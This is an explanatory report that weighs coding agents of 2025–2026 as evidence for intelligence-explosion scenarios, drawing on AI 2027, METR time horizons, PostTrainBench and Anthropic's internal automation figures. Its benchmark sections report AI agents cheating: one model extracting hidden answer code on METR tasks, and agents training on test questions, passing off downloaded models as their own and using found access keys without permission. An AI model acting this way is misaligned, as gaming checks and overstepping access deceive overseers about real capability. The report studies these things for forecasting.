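# Coding agents of 2025 and 2026 as evidence on whether automating AI research leads to an intelligence explosion

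## What do intelligence-explosion scenarios claim about automating AI research?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI drives its own progress so fast that years' worth of advances arrive in months or less (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). The idea is about sixty years old, but outsiders can now check part of it because coding agents came into wide use in 2025 and 2026. These are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. The best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both companies use such agents to build their next models, and scenarios of a rapid takeoff start from that practice.

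### How companies build a frontier model

Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day, begins with a researcher's idea, such as a change to the network's structure, a different mix of training data or a new set of practice tasks. Somebody turns the idea into code. The team runs the code on a tiny model to find the bugs, then trains a somewhat larger model with and without the change and compares the two. If the change helps, the team tests it on a bigger model, because some gains vanish as models grow. The few changes that still help go into the large training run, which can last three months or more. Further training then turns the raw model into something people can use.

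In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, sketch a typical month of research at an AI company. Most of the company's computing power goes to the big training run, and teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with miniature runs in between for debugging. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments.

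Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the researchers' own work into implementation, which means coding, running and monitoring experiments, and selection, which means thinking of experiments, ranking them and working out what the results imply. Coding agents started with implementation because programmers have written huge amounts of code to learn from, and a test can quickly show whether a program works. Nobody has an equally quick and easy test for whether an experiment was worth running.

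Automating research goes further than automating coding, because agents decide what to try as well as implement it, while coding automation leaves those decisions to people. An intelligence explosion also requires automated research to improve the automated researchers enough that progress accelerates sharply. A company could automate all its coding and see only a modest gain, or automate all its research and see the gains shrink over time.

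A related term, recursive self-improvement, refers to AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that current trends, given enough compute, lead to AI systems doing this fully autonomously, but adds, "We are not there yet".

### From Good's essay to dated scenarios

The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in an essay published in 1966 (some authors date it 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument gives a reason to think machines could keep designing better machines, but it doesn't address how much harder each improvement is than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer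 Yudkowsky reframed the issue as one of growth rates, asking what return a mind gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave numerical estimates for the loop in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he described an AI researcher's job as fairly simple: read the literature, think of a question, implement an experiment, interpret it, repeat. He estimated that the chips of 2027 could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents of an AI able to do that job. When he wrote, algorithms were becoming about three times more efficient each year. If the automated researchers compressed a decade of such gains into one year, efficiency would improve 100,000-fold. He expected this tenfold acceleration by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

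Aschenbrenner expected a million times more research effort to bring less than a million times more progress. He thought that scarce compute for experiments was probably the most important bottleneck, but that automated researchers would still get at least ten times as much out of each chip by avoiding bugs and better predicting which experiments would work. The figure of ten is his judgement, backed by conversations with colleagues. He also relayed an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the frontier companies if more research effort helps so much.

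In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether automating AI research could cause an explosion through software alone, without more or better chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also separate the software feedback loop from others in AI development. The software loop gets the most attention because it is the fastest. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but it has to wait for factories to produce a better chip. People who take the loop seriously still disagree about its strength. Kokotajlo and Lifland reported that Davidson gave about even odds that full automation would produce three years of normal progress in one, well below their own expectations.

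### The milestones of AI 2027

AI 2027, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, turned the argument into a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The scenario's central number is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research advances with AI than without it, at the same compute. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

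| Date in the story | Stage | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding and research | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Improved Agent-1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost equal to top experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 (takeoff supplement: 5) |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AIs dominate AI research | 25 (the supplement's figure for a superhuman AI researcher) |
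| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | 50 |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 (supplement) |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence at every cognitive task | 2,000 (supplement) |

These multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to growing compute, so the tenfold multiplier of June 2027 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. Likewise, the 1.5 multiplier of early 2026 would make overall progress about a quarter faster. A change that small could easily be lost in the normal variation of benchmark results, so outsiders would struggle to confirm or refute the scenario's first milestone.

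To have a superhuman coder, a company must be able to use 5 per cent of its compute to run thirty times as many agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as its best engineer. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that this would make the coding in a project about a hundred times faster. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to think about them. If coding takes up half of a project's time and nothing else changes, even instant coding would only double the pace.

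Their higher estimate depends on how a company could use its chips if coding took little time. It could use all of them on its most promising project for a while, because that team would no longer leave them idle while it writes code. They estimate this at a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments adds a factor of 1.2 to 2, wasting fewer runs on bugs another 1.2 to 2, and testing more per experiment 1.1 to 1.5. After a small reduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, the product is 5.8, and they settle on 5. They acknowledge that every one of these factors is a guess.

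The estimates for more capable AIs are rougher. The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which the two authors thought too high. They chose 25 instead, based on small surveys: an informal Twitter poll, five current or former employees of frontier companies, and eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Kokotajlo and Lifland arrive at an intelligence explosion by dividing the time humans would need for each advance by a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research. They guess that humans without AI help, on a fixed stock of chips, would most likely need about 4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, 19 more to reach a superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 to reach general superintelligence. With multipliers that climb from 5 to 2,000, more than a century of work fits into about a year. If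 the multipliers are several times too high, the work takes several years. Their 80 per cent interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100, even assuming the superhuman coder arrives on schedule.

The year in AI 2027's title was the authors' most likely single year for the superhuman coder, not their median, though both critics and admirers have often read it as their central forecast. Their model based on time horizons (how long a task an AI can complete, measured in human working time) gave a median of 2028, and the individual authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2030. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gave the superhuman coder a "substantial chance" of arriving by 2027. On the project's *About Us* page, the authors describe the situation in April 2027, when a superhuman coder has just been built, as the last part of the story that feels anywhere close to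 a robust prediction. Their revised *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full coding automation about three to five years later.

The takeoff dates in AI 2027 all assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so a later arrival would not by itself refute the rest of the scenario. It would weaken it somewhat. AI 2027 says that a later coder should also mean a slower takeoff, because the difficulty of reaching one milestone is evidence about the difficulty of reaching the next.

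### Five premises

Without its dates and characters, the argument needs all of the following to hold:

1. Agents automate the coding in AI research.
2. This raises what researchers produce.
3. Higher output speeds up AI progress, even though compute for experiments stays limited.
4. Agents acquire research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments, trusting the right results and dropping dead ends.
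5. The feedback sustains itself once agents do the research.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next, so it helps to say in advance what should count for each.

For coding, the premise would gain support if agents finished engineering tasks of a day or more on real codebases and their code went into use with little rework. A stall in the length of tasks they can finish would count against it, and so would high benchmark scores for code that maintainers then reject. The AI Futures Project expected a superhuman coder to manage 80 per cent of tasks that take people a year, on an extended version of the tests that the evaluation organisation METR uses. It conceded that creating such long tasks and timing humans on them would probably cost too much. If so, the tests will run out of long enough tasks before agents reach that level.

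Fast coding might still do little for researchers, who also have to check what the agents wrote. Researcher uplift measures how many times more a researcher produces with AI help than without it. The cleanest test would be to give AI tools to researchers at random and count the research they finish. A large gain would support the premise, while no gain would count against it, even if the researchers felt faster. This comparison is becoming hard to make at the frontier companies. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, which leaves few people to compare against. Counts of AI-written code can't replace the comparison, because researchers may use code that AI makes easy to produce for things that were never worth doing by hand.

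If the uplift is real and large, AI progress should accelerate by more than the growth in compute can explain, either in the capabilities of new models or in how little compute an old capability needs. The premise would look doubtful if researchers produced several times as much without progress accelerating, or if finished code had to wait for chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, and it is unclear whether they do. The multiplier cannot be observed directly because it compares a company with an otherwise identical one that has had no help from recent AI, and no such company exists.

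Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument depends heavily on research taste. Without better selection of experiments, they wrote, research would hit sharply diminishing returns because of limits on hardware and waiting times. Their eight respondents thought that a company staffed entirely with its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed with median ones, and that taste alone would account for a factor of 3.25. If agents picked better experiments than experienced researchers do, on questions whose answers later come in, that would be good evidence that machines can acquire this skill. It would be evidence against this if they carried out instructions superbly but then chased dead ends or misread their own results. The scenario requires little taste of agents in 2026, though, since even Agent-2, in January 2027, has only the taste of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile.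 Nobody can yet observe how far taste extends above the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that there is room for a thousandfold improvement or more, and their figures of 250 and 2,000 assume much of that improvement.

The evidence available in late 2026 says least about whether the feedback sustains itself, because this premise concerns a world in which agents already do the research. In Chan and colleagues' account, better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI. This feedback is weakened by diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes such as long training runs that take a long time however capable the researchers are. Past data can support the premise indirectly if they show that returns to research effort, called r, exceed 1, the level above which fully automated research would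 speed up. If the workforce of agents multiplied but progress stayed at its old pace, that would be evidence against the premise.

Estimating r more accurately requires data on how AI companies divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems as researchers, and only the companies have that data. They also use their newest systems internally before anyone else does, so an acceleration could begin well before outsiders could detect it.

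## What software and research tasks can coding agents complete on their own?

METR estimates that in spring 2026 the best coding agents could finish about half of the test tasks that take a skilled programmer a full working day. Its "time horizon" is the most widely cited measure of progress in automating coding. Success on tasks of that length would support the coding premise if the code were also fit for use.

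### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and begins by timing people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. According to a review of the paper, people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.

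An agent then attempts each task six times. It nearly always succeeds on tasks that take people a minute and usually fails on tasks that take them days. METR fits a logistic curve to the decline in between, using the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and k is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR also reads an 80 per cent horizon off the same curve, which is always shorter.

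A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not, as is often assumed, how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

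A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can take over a day and a half of an experienced engineer's job. The human times come from METR's contractors, who start each task without prior context, as a new employee would. Someone who already knew the codebase would probably need less time. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while much real work depends on earlier conversations and colleagues' preferences. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

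### From four minutes to more than 16 hours

In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 60 minutes on METR's revised tasks, although Anthropic gives an hour and a half. OpenAI's o3 reached about two hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the following values for later models from METR's data file in October 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

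| Model | Release | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
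| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR announced the last result only as "at least" 16 hours.

The jump to 12 hours looks less impressive in the 80 per cent column. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the 50 per cent horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80 per cent horizon was only four minutes longer than GPT-5.2's and was shorter than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* noticed this, and some suspected measurement noise. Claude Mythos Preview then doubled the best 80 per cent horizon as well, so the advance by April appears at both thresholds, though the intervals still overlap.

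The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this acceleration comes from the change of tasks, because the old task set gives a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which steepened the trend. But even the old set gives a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, much shorter than seven months.

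*Now 10x/Year* predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had gained a lot by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the scores, but couldn't keep expanding it so fast once it took up a large share of their compute. The values in the table show no slowdown up to April 2026, but they are too imprecise to rule one out.

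### Why the measurements stopped being exact

To locate the 50 per cent point, METR needs tasks on which the agent fails about as often as it succeeds, but few of its tasks are long enough. Of the 228 tasks in the current set, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of these and estimated the lengths of the other 26. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR now warns that any 50 per cent point above 16 hours is unreliable.

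Small samples were a problem even earlier. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the progress of 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, where the original set had only 14 tasks.

The tests began to run out of tasks at a length of about two working days, far short of the year-long tasks that the AI Futures Project had in mind. Longer tasks are expensive to make, and a METR employee described two other obstacles in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. Agents could already do part of MirrorCode, a set of longer tasks built by METR and Epoch AI, before it was finished. Most real work that takes more than 16 hours also isn't self-contained, so METR may eventually abandon the original form of the time horizon.

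Cheating made the results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication.

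By October 2026, METR had added no new models to its public record since May, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that newer model's time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes on tasks that it must do without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. Coding agents normally write out their reasoning, so this result is not comparable with METR's measurements.

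### Tests closer to AI research

METR's time horizon combines results from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research engineering tasks, with results from ordinary software and security tasks. An agent could therefore have a long time horizon and still be weak at research.

CORE-Bench tests one narrow part of research, which is whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code on its data. According to Anthropic, the success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Researchers need this skill because much of their work starts from somebody else's code. But the paper already contains the idea, the experiment and the results, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can come up with an idea or design an experiment.

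*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, turning a raw language model into a useful one. In each run, an agent got one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks to improve on, a single H100 chip and ten hours. It had internet access but no starter code, training data or suggested method, so it had to find the data, write the training program, run it and hand in a trained model. An AI judge checked for cheating, and any run that broke the rules received the original base model's score.

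Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 23.2 per cent. The untrained models scored 7.5 per cent, and the versions their makers had trained for release scored 51.1 per cent. Agents improved quickly, from 9.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. But the untrained models reached 18.1 per cent when they were first shown a few worked examples, in a simpler format. Some of the agents' gains may therefore have come from teaching the models how to lay out an answer.

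Results for individual subjects also varied widely around the average. On function calling, where a model has to write a correct command for a software tool, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the model's score from 1.5 to 75.9 per cent. On competition mathematics, it got the score to 5 per cent. On graduate-level science questions, almost all agents left the models scoring below random guessing.

On a few narrow targets, agents beat the official versions of the models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on a function-calling test, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own release. The agent had to improve performance on only one test, whereas Google needed a model that was good at many things. But the agents also had a disadvantage, because official training takes thousands of chip-hours and they had ten.

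Rank and colleagues also published a log of Claude Opus 4.5 at work. The agent found a set of coding problems online, wrote a filter to keep test questions out of its training data, and started a training run that was far too big. The run used nearly six of the ten hours before timing out. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to a tenth, trained again, fixed a missing file and finished with a score of 37.3 per cent, up from zero. An experienced researcher would probably have estimated the length of the first run before starting it.

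Other agents trained on the test questions, or downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own. Some used access keys they found to generate training data without permission. A company that let such agents do research unsupervised would have to check whether each improvement was real.

Researchers were still using the benchmark in November 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026) uses it to compare agents as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised scores by imposing a fixed workflow on the agent, such as separate stages for planning, data preparation and evaluation. Scores had depended on the software around the model from the start. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20 per cent in OpenAI's Codex program and 7.7 per cent in an open-source alternative.

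Anthropic tests every new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

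Anthropic cautions that the factor of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't mean that the company can train its models 52 times faster. Code that nobody has tuned may offer many easy savings, but engineers have usually already made the easy improvements to the code for a large training run. A change that works on a small model may also fail at full scale, and finding out is expensive. The test does allow comparisons between successive models, and between a model and a person given the same code for a few hours, and Claude improved greatly on both within a year.

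### Would anyone use the code?

SWE-bench was long the standard test of practical programming. It gives an agent a real open-source project and a real bug report, then runs the project's tests on the agent's fix. Models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, no longer measured frontier ability. OpenAI cited flaws in the tests and contamination, meaning models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training.

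Even a valid pass doesn't show that a project would accept the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68 per cent of the human fixes, so METR scores each model by dividing its approval rate by 68 per cent. A model with 34 per cent of its fixes approved would score 50 out of 100.

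With that correction, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automated tests, and they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't solve the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. Later models' failures were less serious. Claude Opus 4 passed the maintainers' review only slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but many more of its failures involved only code quality.

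The study probably understates what agents can do in ordinary use. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a fix after review. METR says it has not found a fundamental limit, and it suspects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. By mid-2026 many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was about as good as human code, but that is an opinion from inside the company, not the result of a blind review.

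The fixes were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines in the human versions, so the study can't show how usable a day's worth of agent code is. In an earlier METR exercise, the changes averaged more than 500 lines. On 18 such tasks, METR (2025) found that early-2025 agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because it lacked adequate tests, had formatting faults or was poorly written.

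### Tasks that are cheap to check

The mergeability study suggests that benchmarks overstate what agents can do, but for some kinds of work they may understate it. In early 2026 agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Each would take a person weeks or months. The results had faults, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, notes that they were better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

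Ryan Greenblatt offers an explanation in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). He estimated that the 50 per cent horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks for software tasks that need no new ideas and can be checked easily with few resources. He had expected it to be four times as long. For tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, he thought the horizon was a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. If METR's figure is 12 hours, the agent's horizon would be about six working weeks on the first kind of task and four to six hours on the second.

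Agents do better on tasks that are easy to check because they can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for days. They will make bad decisions, but failed tests expose many of these before they do lasting damage. Companies can also train models more easily on such tasks, because a computer can score millions of attempts. Greenblatt thinks agents benefit more from checking their own work as they run than from the easier training. But even for these tasks, he put the horizon for 90 per cent success at hours or days.

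Much of this rests on Greenblatt's own trials. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, along with one or two hours' worth of written guidance. He judged that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. He also asked them to improve an AI research result that experts had already optimised well. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly through small adjustments, because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. This result tempers the factor of 52, which came from code with plenty of room for improvement. The factor of 20 is an informed guess, because Greenblatt kept the exact tasks private and estimated the human times himself. The browser and the compiler make the direction of his claim more credible.

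A reply to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that agents may do well at building a compiler as much because the work is easy to divide as because the result is easy to check. A large team could build the pieces of a compiler with little knowledge of the whole. If the success comes from training on checkable tasks, companies can extend it by building more such tasks, but if it comes mostly from divisibility, more of this training will help less with research problems that one mind has to understand as a whole.

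Most AI research is not cheap to check. Greenblatt sorts the work roughly as follows.

| Work in AI research | Cheap to check? |
|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment or architecture | Yes, by comparing it with a slow, correct version at small scale |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Mostly |
| Testing prompts and agent software against a good, cheap benchmark | Yes |
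| Building practice tasks for reinforcement learning; collecting data | Unclear, because flaws can be hard to see |
| Optimising a full-scale training run | Often not, because the check itself is an expensive experiment |
| Choosing, setting up and interpreting most experiments | No, because it takes costly runs or good judgement |

This division helps explain why agents did so much better on Anthropic's speed test than on PostTrainBench. Both have a clear numerical goal, but an agent can time a small program over and over, while a training run can take hours to produce a score. An agent may therefore have time for only a few training runs and has to choose them well. Claude Opus 4.5's first run on PostTrainBench timed out.

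Greenblatt expected that if agents became very good only at tasks that are easy to check, AI research would speed up moderately until something else held it back. When he tried to automate small AI safety projects, agents could do relatively straightforward pieces that would take a person from a day to a few weeks. Their main weakness was poor judgement, and they tended to think a result was good when it wasn't. He often made up for this by having them do the work far more thoroughly than a person would need to. The difficulty remains with more capable models. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

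## How much of their own work do AI companies say AI now does?

Anthropic reports that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI that month, agents ran for about three hours for every hour the research staff worked. These figures come from real work inside the companies, including the messy tasks that benchmarks leave out. They are the best public evidence on how far the companies have automated coding. But they measure different things, and most measure activity, which can grow much faster than research progress.

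### Who writes the code?

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that as of May Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. This figure excludes drafts that engineers threw away. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure than Anthropic's own text.

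Google has given less detail. Its parent company, Alphabet, says AI generates half of Google's new code (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Most of Google's programmers work on search, advertising, phones and other products, so this is weak evidence of how the company builds its models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". Elsewhere AI's share of the code appears to be much smaller. Claude Code accounts for 4.5 per cent of public code changes on GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, though other agents add to AI's total share.

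The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another. The two can't both give exactly eight, because output was already rising in 2025, but the measure is too rough for the difference to matter much.

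Together, the two figures suggest that much of Claude's code is extra. Suppose an engineer merged one unit of code a day in 2024 and merges eight now. If Claude writes 80 per cent of the eight, the engineer still writes 1.6 units, more than before, but at 90 per cent the engineer writes only 0.8. This calculation assumes that both figures count lines in the same way, and some employees have stopped writing code altogether. Still, unless Claude's true share is well above 90 per cent, most of what it writes adds to the old output rather than replacing it.

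Anthropic calls the factor of eight "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the count. A 2025 post on the Redwood Research blog guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code that has little value.

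Thomas Kwa of METR explored what the factor of eight implies with a simple model. Engineers also plan, read, discuss and review. Let s be the share of their time that this other work took before agents arrived, and suppose each line of code still needs as much of it as before. Then even instant coding could multiply the output of code by no more than

1 / s

If the other work took half of an engineer's time, output could only double. For output to rise eightfold, the other work must have taken an eighth of the time or less, which is hard to believe of most engineering jobs. More likely, agents have also taken over some of the other work, or people now put less thought into each line because the average line matters less. A reader of Kwa's post illustrated the second possibility with a team that can test more product ideas in code than before but finds good ones about as often. Some of Kwa's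 colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

One of Anthropic's examples shows why such code is hard to value. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists the project among work that would not have happened without Claude, so it evidently didn't think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time. They were useful, but counting them as four years of progress would greatly overstate their value.

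Human review of all this code has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, The Next Web reports. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so this is a real gain, but the other two thirds would still have reached users.

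### Success as judged by Claude

Anthropic also estimates how often its employees' Claude Code sessions succeed. A Claude model counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. The company sorts the tasks into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. The success rate on open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

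In one such session, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

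A session shows whether the user objected, but the judge can easily miss a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. Ryan Greenblatt found that agents tend to rate a result as good when it isn't, and a judge from the same family of models may do the same. In METR's blind review of fixes to open-source projects, maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automated tests. Claude is probably also lenient when it judges Claude's work, but how lenient is unknown.

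The success rate also depends on which tasks employees give Claude. It rises with no change in the model if they learn which open-ended problems suit it, and can fall even as the model improves if they start handing over harder ones. Anthropic warns that changing workloads can move the rates in the short term. But changes in task choice alone are unlikely to explain a gain of 50 points in half a year, particularly since METR's time horizon for the best Claude model more than tripled over about the same period.

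### Anthropic's automation index

Code is only part of AI research, so Anthropic also set out to measure the rest. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an automation index, along with measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. The index is meant to measure how much of the next Claude the current Claude is building.

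A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model development. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 nodes, from broad areas of work down to 378 narrow task categories. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind of task a level of automation.

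The levels come from the research group Epoch AI and resemble the scale for self-driving cars. They run from AL0, where AI plays no part, through AI assistance, collaboration and AI leadership, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, an AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

In August the grader found no kind of work that Claude did fully autonomously. Claude led about 26 per cent of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent.

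The index covers far more of the research process than a count of code does, and writing ten times as many lines doesn't move a task up the scale. But the jump from under 1 to 26 per cent may make the change look more sudden than it was. A task counts towards the 26 per cent only once it moves from collaboration to leadership on the scale. If many tasks were just below that threshold in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have pushed many of them past it at once. The average level for each month would show whether this happened.

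Another difficulty is that Anthropic drew the tasks from July's records, by which time researchers had been using agents heavily for months. Some of that work may exist only because agents made it easy, like the 800 fixes. A reader on the Redwood Research blog argued that measures of the "fraction of work done by AIs" are relatively useless because having AI changes what work a company does. If a company adds many small tasks that an agent can lead, the automated share of its work rises even if people do the same work as before.

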